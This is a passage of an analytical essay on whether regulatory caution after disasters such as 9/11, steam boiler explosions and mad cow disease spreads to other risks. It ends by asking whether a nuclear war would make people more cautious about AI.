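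The stronger cockpit doors also created a new danger. In March 2015 a co-pilot for the airline Germanwings locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

### Ports, reactors and chemical plants

The Maritime Transportation Security Act of November 2002 required ports and ships to assess their weaknesses and prepare security plans. A month later, governments agreed on similar rules for international shipping. But a senator had introduced the American bill in July 2001, when the main worries were smuggling and theft. Al-Qaeda had also bombed a US Navy ship, the *Cole*, in 2000. The hijackings therefore seem to have sped up an existing bill and turned it towards terrorism.

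More than 2 million people now hold the identity card that workers need to enter secure areas of American ports unescorted. Checks on these cards were patchy by 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Audit finds maritime TWIC program weakened by inspection, card reader gaps*. Most sites do not have to use electronic readers, and one worker whose card the TSA had cancelled got in with his father's. Some airport workers also received security badges before their background checks were complete, according to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*.

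In February 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to strengthen their defences. It also told them to prepare for an explosion or fire that destroyed a large part of the plant, such as one caused by an airliner crash. Plants had to plan how they would keep the fuel cool without their normal equipment.

This preparation would have been just as useful in an accident, because plans for coping with damage, unlike guards and fences, can work whatever caused it. American officials described the measures to Japan's nuclear regulator, which did not pass them on to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. In 2012 an inquiry for the Japanese parliament concluded that the company might have prevented the 2011 accident if it had adopted them.

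Security rules for chemical plants took longer. In October 2001 Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law that would have pushed companies towards safer chemicals and processes, but the industry opposed it and the full Senate never voted on it. Congress did not give the Department of Homeland Security authority over chemical plant security until 2006, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) took effect the following year. According to Quartz, they applied to any site, including farming and drug businesses, with enough of certain chemicals.

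The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains how the standards worked. Companies reported their chemical stocks to the department, which screened more than 40,000 sites and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Those sites had to write plans that met 18 standards, on matters such as fences, staff checks and emergency response, but they could choose their own methods.

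These standards are close to the best evidence of transfer. They were binding and cost companies money, although terrorists had not caused a disaster at an American chemical plant. In HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, the agency that ran the programme calls it a "direct response" to 9/11. However, the department was slow to enforce it. A congressman said at a hearing that officials had approved none of more than 4,000 security plans by the end of 2011 (The Washington Times, 2012).

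The standards lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress had made them temporary. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew them for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. He argued that the standards burdened business and duplicated other programmes. According to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023), he also said that every company has its own incentive to protect hazardous chemicals. Paul was partly right about duplication. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found some overlap with six of the eight other programmes it examined. It also found gaps, because the law exempted some sites.

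Many companies wanted the programme back, partly because they cannot check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist themselves. It had still not returned in 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published that September, says that 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk site in 2025. It urges the department to offer voluntary checks on staff. Unlike the chemical programme, the TSA has never needed a vote to renew it, because Congress made it permanent.

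### Germs and the anthrax letters

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required laboratories that held certain dangerous germs or toxins to register, and required the government to check the people who handled them. Earlier rules, which Congress passed in 1996 after a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by mail, had mainly covered shipments.

The 2002 law is weak evidence that caution spread from aircraft, because the anthrax attacks of 2001 are a more obvious reason for a law about germs. A week after the hijackings, someone began posting letters that contained anthrax bacteria to journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The hijackings probably made the letters more frightening, since many Americans assumed that the same enemy had sent them, but Congress would have had good reason to act on the letters alone.

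The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

By then officials had become more careful about who could obtain pathogens, but the government had also greatly expanded the kind of research Ivins did. The National Institutes of Health spent about $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and more than $1.5 billion a year soon afterwards. Universities and agencies built more high-containment laboratories, and more people learned to handle deadly germs. In 2007 the GAO warned that no single federal agency knew how many of these laboratories there were.

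### Attacks before accidents

The hijackings gave officials reasonable grounds for guarding ports and chemical plants. These sites had little in common with airliners, but al-Qaeda intended to kill large numbers of Americans, which made a disaster more likely anywhere it could attack. Officials had no new reason to worry about corroded pipes or hurricanes, and they paid much less attention to these.

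Accident rules for chemical plants existed before 9/11 but made little progress after it. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. The security standards required the company to tell the Department of Homeland Security that it stored ammonium nitrate, but it had not done so. Federal investigators later said that someone had started the fire deliberately, though nobody has been charged. Whatever started the fire, the ammonium nitrate was in a wooden building close to homes and a school.

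President Barack Obama ordered a review that led to stricter accident rules in 2017, including independent audits and, for some industries, a study of safer technology. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the Trump administration cancelled most of the changes in 2019, the Biden administration rewrote the rules, and in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing to change them again.

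Fear of attack also made it harder for the public to learn about accident risks. After Bhopal, Congress gave communities a right to know about dangerous chemicals nearby. In 1999 it restricted access to companies' estimates of how far a release might spread, partly because terrorists might use them to choose targets. After 9/11 the EPA took companies' risk plans off its website, so people living near a plant could no longer look them up at home.

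Some sites replaced dangerous chemicals with safer ones. Washington's main sewage works kept chlorine in rail tankers a few miles from the Capitol. Within months of the attacks it switched to a form of bleach that cannot release a comparable cloud of gas, which protected its neighbours from accidents as well as terrorists. Congress did not require other works to do the same, and it exempted waterworks from the chemical security standards.

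### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

In March 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), until then an independent agency that dealt mostly with floods, storms and earthquakes, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department drew up 15 scenarios to guide national emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism.

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. Tens of thousands waited for days in the city without enough food or water. In February 2006 a House committee reported that emergency managers had been warning for years about FEMA's decline. Many blamed the loss of experienced staff and the Department of Homeland Security's decision to separate preparing for disasters from responding to them.

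A Senate committee also found FEMA unready but wanted a stronger agency inside the same department, so it evidently did not think the merger was the whole problem. The city and state had evacuated too few people without cars, the levees had design faults, and FEMA's director had little experience of disasters. Birkland warns in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that official reports on disasters tend to favour simple explanations and shift blame away from the powerful, and the claim that terrorism distracted FEMA would be one such simple explanation.

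But officials had missed another lesson of 9/11. The 9/11 Commission had described agencies that received warnings and failed to act on them together, a weakness that can make any disaster worse. In the four years after the attacks, the government spent much less time correcting the failures that had let al-Qaeda succeed than guarding against al-Qaeda. In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise in which a simulated hurricane flooded New Orleans, and planners were still working on what they had learned from it when Katrina hit.

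### Sunstein on terrorism and climate change

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asks why the United States acted so forcefully against terrorism and did so little about climate change, when both could lead to catastrophe. He points out that the Iraq war had already cost the country more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases.

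Sunstein thinks that Americans were weighing costs and benefits intuitively. They expected action against terrorism to protect them soon and at an acceptable price, whereas cutting emissions seemed to offer them little in the near future. He argues that several habits of thought distorted this judgement:

- People think a danger is likelier if they can easily recall an example, and everyone remembered the falling towers.
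- When a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, they concentrate on how bad it is and neglect how likely it is. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists exploit this habit.
- They are outraged by harm from an identifiable enemy, and climate change has none.
- They give too little weight to harm in the distant future.

He concludes that Americans would accept costly action against climate change only if the cost came to seem low, or if new information, perhaps from a striking disaster, convinced them that they would benefit soon.

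A sceptic could reply that some of the difference was reasonable, since terrorists adapt and may strike again if nobody stops them, while no country can halt warming alone. 9/11 did not cause the neglect of climate change either. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. Sunstein's comparison is good evidence that the new caution did not extend to climate change, but not that it displaced concern about climate change.

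### Deaths on the road

In other cases, fear of terrorism led people to take more of another risk. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks because people drove instead of flying, about six times the number of passengers on the four hijacked aircraft. By his figures, driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

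Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Driving increased over the same period, and at first it grew fastest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic.

| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
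| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

To estimate the deaths, Gigerenzer took the average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine a month, because crashes had been slightly more common in early 2001. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths.

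Estimates of the extra road deaths depend heavily on the baseline. Gigerenzer's first estimate, for the last three months of 2001, was 353. Other researchers used the trend from early 2001 and estimated 1,018 for the same period. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) disputes that there was any national effect, reporting no significant rise in miles driven or traffic deaths across the country. It reports an effect only in the region near the attacks, where stress may have made people drive worse. But its test of miles driven used nine monthly totals and had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise of the size it observed. A comparison of individual states shows a rise in driving, which was largest in states near New York and in those with the most highway per person.

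A reply that borrows the title of Gigerenzer's first paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, objects that national totals cannot show why particular people were driving. The people who died may not have been the ones who had given up flying. Some travellers may also have driven because airport security had become slow rather than out of fear. Gigerenzer acknowledges that his figure is an estimate and that his method cannot rule out every other explanation.

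The results from other countries are mixed. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths did not rise. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found that Londoners used the Underground less after the July 2005 bombings, and that more cyclists had accidents. Whether avoiding one danger leads to more deaths seems to depend on what people do instead.

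### The one percent doctrine

Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind described how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. If there was a 1% chance that they were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

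Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, but an official who treats the attack as certain would accept a war that killed 50,000 people to prevent it. The doctrine also contradicts itself if officials apply it to both sides of a decision. An invasion has more than a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong, so anyone who treated that chance as a certainty would never invade.

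Bush used similar reasoning about Iraq. In October 2002 he said the country could not wait for final proof of Saddam Hussein's weapons, because that proof might come as "a mushroom cloud". In an interview with The Real News Network, Sunstein said thinking about the worst case had helped win public support for the war. Anger may have helped too, although the experiments on fear and anger provide only limited evidence for that. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

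The doctrine may not have caused the war. Congress had made removing Saddam official American policy in 1998, and some of Bush's advisers had wanted to do it long before 9/11. They may have chosen the war first and the argument for it afterwards, as sceptics say American leaders did with the Munich analogy. Even so, most Americans probably would not have supported an invasion in 2003 without the hijackings.

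### Surveillance and drones

Officials were much less cautious about technologies that might help find or kill terrorists. In October 2001 Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' communications without court orders. Later that month, 45 days after the attacks, he signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's powers to search and monitor people. Only one senator voted against it.

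According to Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), almost half of Americans in a 2001 poll strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 the figure had fallen to 30%. The NSA still went on collecting records of most Americans' phone calls until 2015, two years after one of its contractors, Edward Snowden, revealed the programme. In 2014 an official oversight board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

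Armed drones followed a similar course. A week before the attacks, Bush's senior advisers were still debating whether the CIA should fire missiles from a Predator drone and who would have the authority to do it. By October the agency was flying armed Predators over Afghanistan.

After 9/11, officials restricted chemical plants because they thought al-Qaeda might use them, but rushed to build surveillance systems because they saw them as protection against al-Qaeda. Surveillance systems can also do harm, so a general fear of powerful technology would have slowed them too.

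In 2002 the Pentagon began Total Information Awareness, a research programme to search for signs of terrorism in huge collections of personal data, such as travel and credit card records. The project alarmed both parties, and in September 2003 Congress cut off most of its funding, but intelligence agencies continued several parts of it under other names.

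## Do regulators become more careful in general, or only about what went wrong?

The rules that followed 9/11 extended to ports and chemical plants because officials feared an enemy who could attack those too. Most disasters involve no enemy, so regulators have to decide how far the lesson applies. Steam boilers are a simple early case because similar boilers powered boats, factories and trains, and could burst in all three.

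### Steam boilers

Steamboat explosions led to the first federal safety law in the United States. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes Congress reacting to one spectacular explosion after another. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The House of Representatives then approved an inspection law that the Senate had already passed.

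The 1838 law was weak because boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit and inspectors had no standard to apply. Congress tried again in 1852, after seven explosions in eight months had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Inspectors now had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. But the new system covered only boats that carried passengers, and other boats stayed under the 1838 rules for many years.

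The 1852 law seems to have worked. Explosions per mile travelled had been falling for decades as boilers improved, so Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward. From 1853 to 1860 the actual rate averaged a little over a third of the projected one. Better water pumps came into wide use just before the law and may explain part of the difference. Even so, by 1860 people worried about boilers in factories or on trains could point to a remedy inspectors had already tried.

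The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), saw the steamboat laws as part of a wider change, as Americans gradually stopped trusting owners' self-interest to keep the public safe. If he was right, that change took a very long time to affect how other boilers were regulated. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and the federal government remained reluctant to regulate industry.

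Rules for factory boilers came only after a separate disaster. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. Two years later the state set up a Board of Boiler Rules. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors credits it with prompting the first national boiler construction code in 1915, 63 years after the second steamboat law.

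Congress did not require railways to keep locomotive boilers safe until 1911. No single explosion seems to have prompted Congress to act. The engineers' union, now called BLET, backed the law after campaigning for years over deaths among railway workers. In *Running Out of Steam*, Aldrich (2007) finds that federal inspection sharply reduced defects in locomotives through the 1920s, so people probably died because of the long delay.

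South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005, after 20 bills in 30 years. The law's supporters succeeded partly by leaving out other pressure vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, which can burst much as boilers do. Companies that used those vessels had objected to including them. While the bill was before the state's House, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family helped persuade the governor not to veto the bill.

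In Britain, too, passengers got protection before workers did. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, cites laws covering boilers on trains in 1840 and on passenger steamships in 1851. In the same years, boiler explosions on land killed many people and led to inquiries, but not to regular government inspection. Legislators seem to have cared more about whom a boiler endangered than about how similar it was to boilers that had exploded.

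From the 1820s, the French government set safety standards for both gas lighting and high-pressure steam engines, according to Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards*. Both inventions had recently arrived from Britain, and the Academy of Sciences devised the standards for both. A state can evidently be careful about two unlike technologies at once, but the French did not need a catastrophe with one to become careful about the other.

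### A hundred risks chosen at random

Boilers may be a special case. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) is a much larger comparison of how early and how strictly the two regulate risks. Most earlier work had looked at a few famous disputes. Europe looks cautious in the disputes over hormones in beef and genetically modified food, but that result may depend entirely on which disputes a researcher picks.

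To avoid this, the team gathered 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic studies of what people fear. Removing duplicates and risks from other regions left 2,878 risks, ranging from workplace hazards and pollution to crime and sport. The team drew 100 at random and scored each one for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the evidence was inconclusive. For example, if the United States had banned a chemical in 1975 and Europe had followed in 1985, the chemical would score −1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of about −0.29. Two researchers scored each risk separately and then resolved their differences.

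Across all 100 risks, the average was very close to zero. Between the first five years and the last five, it moved towards Europe by 0.12, or by 0.06 when the team gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. The average would move by 0.06 if three of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones and nothing else changed.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
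|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the team found no rules on either side. Of the 35 risks with a clear shift, 21 moved towards Europe. If coin tosses had decided the directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

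These figures are hard to reconcile with a general rise in caution on only one side of the Atlantic, because that should have moved most of the scores in the same direction. But they cannot rule out a rise that both sides shared. If Chernobyl had made every government stricter about everything, the gap between Europe and the United States would have stayed the same. The scores also measure what laws required, not whether anyone enforced them, and they weight trivial and grave risks equally.

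Brendon Swedlow, one of the team, led a 2009 follow-up in *Law & Policy* that proposed choosing cases for detailed study from the same list, so that researchers could look for causes without returning to the famous disputes. That is a sensible plan for explaining the pattern, but the scores alone do not link any rule to a disaster.

The project grew into a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Fabry and Garbasso (2014), summarizing the book, describe caution on both sides as "occasional and selective". For example, in response to mad cow disease, European governments were stricter about beef, while the United States moved early to protect its blood supply. In 1999 American regulators told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996.

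### Vogel's run of failures

The political scientist David Vogel interprets the same decades differently. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), he argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, and have generally been less strict since. His examples of stricter American rules from the earlier period, listed in The Regulatory Review, include those on pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs.

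Vogel's explanation includes a run of regulatory failures. In the 1980s French officials let haemophiliacs receive blood products contaminated with HIV. The mad cow crisis followed in 1996, and in 1999 dioxin got into Belgian animal feed. If he is right, caution transferred on a large scale, because each failure weakened Europeans' faith in regulators generally and voters then demanded stricter rules on risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

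The random sample gives this little support, but Vogel can fairly reply that most of the 100 risks are obscure, whereas climate change, industrial chemicals and genetically modified food affect whole economies. Europe could have become much stricter on a few large questions and still have looked average on a hundred mostly small ones. The two findings are therefore compatible if Vogel's claim is only about prominent risks. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, accept that both books help to set an agenda for research.

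Timing is a bigger problem for the explanation. The European Community decided to ban growth hormones in beef in the 1980s and adopted its first directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990, six years before anyone linked mad cow disease to human deaths. The crisis could have strengthened the movement towards stricter rules, but not started it. The explanation also fits the types of risk badly, since the scandals concerned food and medicine, yet the confidence-weighted scores moved towards Europe by 0.19 for ecological risks and only 0.07 for health risks.

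Besides failures, Vogel cites political changes and the growing role of the European Union (EU). According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief, Republicans turned against new regulation after 1990, and Sweden, Finland and Austria, all with strong environmental policies, joined the EU in 1995. Both changes could have happened without anyone learning from a catastrophe.

### Mad cow disease and genetically modified food

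Genetically modified (GM) food is the case that best supports Vogel's argument, because it met fierce resistance in Europe soon after the mad cow crisis even though it had caused no disaster.

British vets identified mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle, in 1986. Cattle had caught it from feed that contained the remains of other cattle. For a decade ministers assured the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was exposure to infected cattle. Within a week the EU banned exports of British beef. The human disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

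A month before the mad cow announcement, two British supermarket chains had begun to sell purée made from GM tomatoes. They labelled it clearly and charged less than for ordinary purée. It kept selling well for about two years after the announcement, so shoppers who had just learned that officials were wrong about beef did not immediately refuse GM tomatoes.

Resistance to GM crops grew after unlabelled American soya, a mix of GM and ordinary beans, reached Europe in late 1996. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had approved. The EU stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 and did not resume until 2004. In June 1999 five governments promised to block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. By then British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

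Surveys suggest that trust mattered, but they do not show that mad cow disease destroyed it. In a Eurobarometer poll in late 1996, far more people chose environmental or consumer groups than public authorities as the source they trusted most to tell the truth about GM crops. But Europeans had answered similar questions about biotechnology in much the same way in 1991 and 1993, before the crisis. Between 1996 and 1999, support for GM food fell in most EU countries while support for medical uses of genetic engineering stayed high, so the public's caution did not extend to every use of the technology.

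Distrust may also result from disliking GM food. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon tested this with British survey data in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005). Their results fitted better with people judging regulators by their general feeling about GM food than with trust in regulators determining that feeling. If so, a poll that finds both distrust and opposition provides little evidence of which came first.

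Several other explanations do not depend on mad cow disease:

- Campaigners had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s, especially in Denmark and in Germany, which already had its gene technology law. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were ready when the soya arrived.
- A few large supermarket chains dominated food sales in countries such as Britain. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in 2003 that campaigners could press these companies more easily than they could press America's more scattered food industry. Once one chain had dropped GM ingredients, its rivals risked losing customers if they kept them.
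- Many European farmers had little to gain, because the first GM crops were mainly soya, maize and cotton with traits that suited large American farms. European makers of pesticides also stood to lose sales to crops that needed fewer of them.

Comparing countries further weakens the case that mad cow disease explains opposition to GM crops. Britain had by far the most cases, but its government supported GM crops and was not one of the five that promised to block approvals. Austria had not found any infected cows when more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in April 1997. They had certainly heard about the British crisis, but their opposition to GM food was stronger than one would expect from their own country's experience of the disease.

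The crisis probably did contribute to distrust of GM food in Britain, where the same agriculture ministry had promoted farming, reassured the public about beef and helped oversee GM food. A shopper could doubt that a modified tomato was safe because the same officials were vouching for it, even if she saw no resemblance between the tomato and a sick cow. This is the reasonable kind of generalisation, like worrying about a waterworks because its inspector took bribes at a battery warehouse. It also explains why the government's main reforms concerned who regulated food. In 2000 Britain opened a Food Standards Agency, which covered all food and did not answer to the agriculture ministry, and the EU set up its own food safety authority two years later.

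Mobile phones are a more distant test. In 2000 a British expert group found no evidence that they were harming people's health but still advised discouraging children from unnecessary calls. Adam Burgess, in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution* (2004), argues that the memory of mad cow disease had made officials afraid to offer plain reassurance again. If he is right, caution learned from a food crisis spread to an unrelated technology. That caution was limited, though, since the government handed out leaflets but kept licensing phone masts.

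European caution about GM food also did not extend to animal feed, where restrictions would have cost the most. Throughout the halt in approvals, European farmers fed their animals imported soya, much of it from GM varieties that the EU had already approved. Without these imports, they would have struggled to find enough protein for their livestock. The labelling rules introduced in 2003 did not apply to meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on GM soya.

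### Spillover in Congress

Laws can also spread because politicians have learned how to pass them. John Kingdon called this "spillover" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues get attention in Washington. When a new kind of law passes, its supporters have a precedent, a coalition and a reputation for winning, so they look for a related issue where the same argument might work. Opponents who lost the first fight find it harder to call such a law unthinkable.

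Safety was one of his examples, and he drew on earlier work by the political scientist Jack Walker (1977), *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate*. Congress passed its first major car safety law in September 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry. About 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, but no single crash prompted the law. The law proved popular, and senators and their staff turned to other dangers. Congress passed laws on safety in coal mines in 1969 and in workplaces generally in 1970.

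The coal law had its own causes. In November 1968 an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, and early in 1969 about 43,000 miners closed the state's mines for three weeks over lung disease. Congress would probably have acted even if it had never regulated car safety. The workplace law is a better example of spillover, because no comparable disaster came just before it. But trade unions had wanted such a law for years, and President Lyndon Johnson had proposed one in 1968, so the success on car safety may only have contributed to its passage.

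Kingdon's other main example of spillover led to less regulation. After Congress loosened its control of airlines in 1978, reformers used the same arguments to free trucking and railways from many rules in 1980. Spillover can therefore spread deregulation as easily as caution, depending on which policy has just succeeded. A catastrophe matters chiefly because it can produce the first success. Politicians who banned one technology after a disaster would have practice they could use to ban others, just as politicians who learned that voters reward them for removing rules would be readier to remove more.

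### Oil spills, reactors and banks

Disasters have long prompted new rules. Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014) gives nineteenth-century examples, including mining accidents, train crashes and cholera. *Policy Shock* (2017), which he edited with Jonathan Wiener and two other colleagues, compares how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to stricter standards and new agencies. At an earlier conference on the project, Wiener said that crises lead to new regulation only "sometimes". Wiener (2014) also suggested that a disaster may cause more outrage in a safer society, because people there do not expect it.

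The American oil industry shows how narrow the lesson can be even within one business. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and a year later Congress required new tankers to have double hulls. Congress did much less to prevent blowouts at offshore wells, although one had covered beaches in Santa Barbara, California, with oil in 1969. In April 2010 a blowout beneath the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and spilled far more oil than the tanker had. The government then stopped deepwater drilling for several months and split up the agency that had both policed the industry's safety and collected money from it.

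After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to look beyond the mortgages that had set it off. A 2010 law created a council of regulators to watch for threats anywhere in the American financial system. This was an attempt at general caution, but it covered only finance, and nobody gave a similar council the job of looking for dangers in chemistry or biology.

The presidential commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* accident recommended that oil companies copy a safety practice from the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they knew that a meltdown at one could ruin them all. The commission warned oil companies to keep their own version separate from the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, but in 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety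 inside that group.

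## Would horror at a nuclear war make people more cautious about AI?

Oil companies turned to the nuclear industry's methods only after a disaster of their own. To become more careful about AI, survivors of a nuclear war would have to learn from a disaster involving a different technology, and AI might have played no part in the war.

The argument that a nuclear war would make people more cautious about AI has four steps. A war that killed millions of people would make the survivors take threats to civilisation seriously. They would count AI among those threats, because many experts already class it with nuclear weapons. They would be slower to believe officials and scientists who promised that a dangerous technology was under control. And they would act while it was still possible to restrain AI.

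If each step had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. Distrust of officials may not be essential, since people can also restrict a technology on official advice. Without that step, the chance rises to about 34%. The 70% figure is invented, but someone could find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

### Taking extinction seriously

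People already hear that AI might end civilisation, and few do anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public campaign because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, a pattern the researchers checked by testing messages on 1,063 people.

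A nuclear war would remove some of these obstacles, because people who had lost relatives would not find mass death abstract. But it would not help anyone grasp how quickly AI improves. If people respond mainly to harms close to them, survivors would think first about fallout, food and the remaining warheads. Some might even conclude from their survival that civilisation is tougher than they had thought.

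The essay *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* is more hopeful that vivid disasters make people cautious. Its author thinks Cold War leaders would have found it easier to use nuclear weapons if they had never seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but admits to relying on intuition rather than research. Even if the author is right, those leaders became cautious about the same technology that had caused the disaster. The essay then asks whether a survivable AI disaster would make people safer from AI, which is a different question from whether a nuclear war would.

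### Classing AI with nuclear weapons

The best evidence that people already group AI with nuclear weapons is a May 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In it, leading figures in AI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked 4,800 Americans to rate what AI might do. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They also thought a catastrophe was less likely, but expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened.

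Survivors might not need to notice the resemblance on their own. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most students could use an analogy once someone had pointed it out, and the 2023 statement could serve as such a hint.

However, the statement compares how bad the dangers are and leaves out what causes them. A war is evidence about AI only if the two dangers share a cause, such as rivalry between governments that each fear falling behind. Survivors who thought an arms race had caused the war would have good reason to worry about a race to build AI, and much more reason than those who blamed one reckless president.

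### Doubting reassurances

For decades, governments with nuclear weapons have told their citizens that deterrence keeps the peace. A nuclear war would discredit the people who said so, and voters might then doubt anyone who called AI safe. British shoppers had a similar reason to doubt GM food after the mad cow crisis, because the ministry that vouched for it had also vouched for beef.

But reassurance about AI comes from different people, mostly at companies. A survivor who despised generals might think better of engineers who had not carried out the attacks, though this would be less likely if their companies had also supplied the armed forces.

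Distrust could also make restraint harder. To limit AI, people would need to trust a regulator to inspect data centres honestly and rival countries to keep their promises. After a nuclear war, many might trust neither. Some would refuse to help the military, as Norbert Wiener did, but the weapons programmes of his time continued without him.

### Acting in time

Congress took five years after 9/11 to authorise security standards for chemical plants, even though it already knew how to regulate them. AI might change a great deal in five years.

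The war may also come late in AI's development. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the risk of nuclear war will rise as the world approaches an AI "takeoff", a period of very fast progress in which AI automates scientific research. Governments might then doubt each other's promises, hide what their systems can do, or attack before a rival pulls ahead. If so, a nuclear war would be most likely when AI was hardest to restrain.

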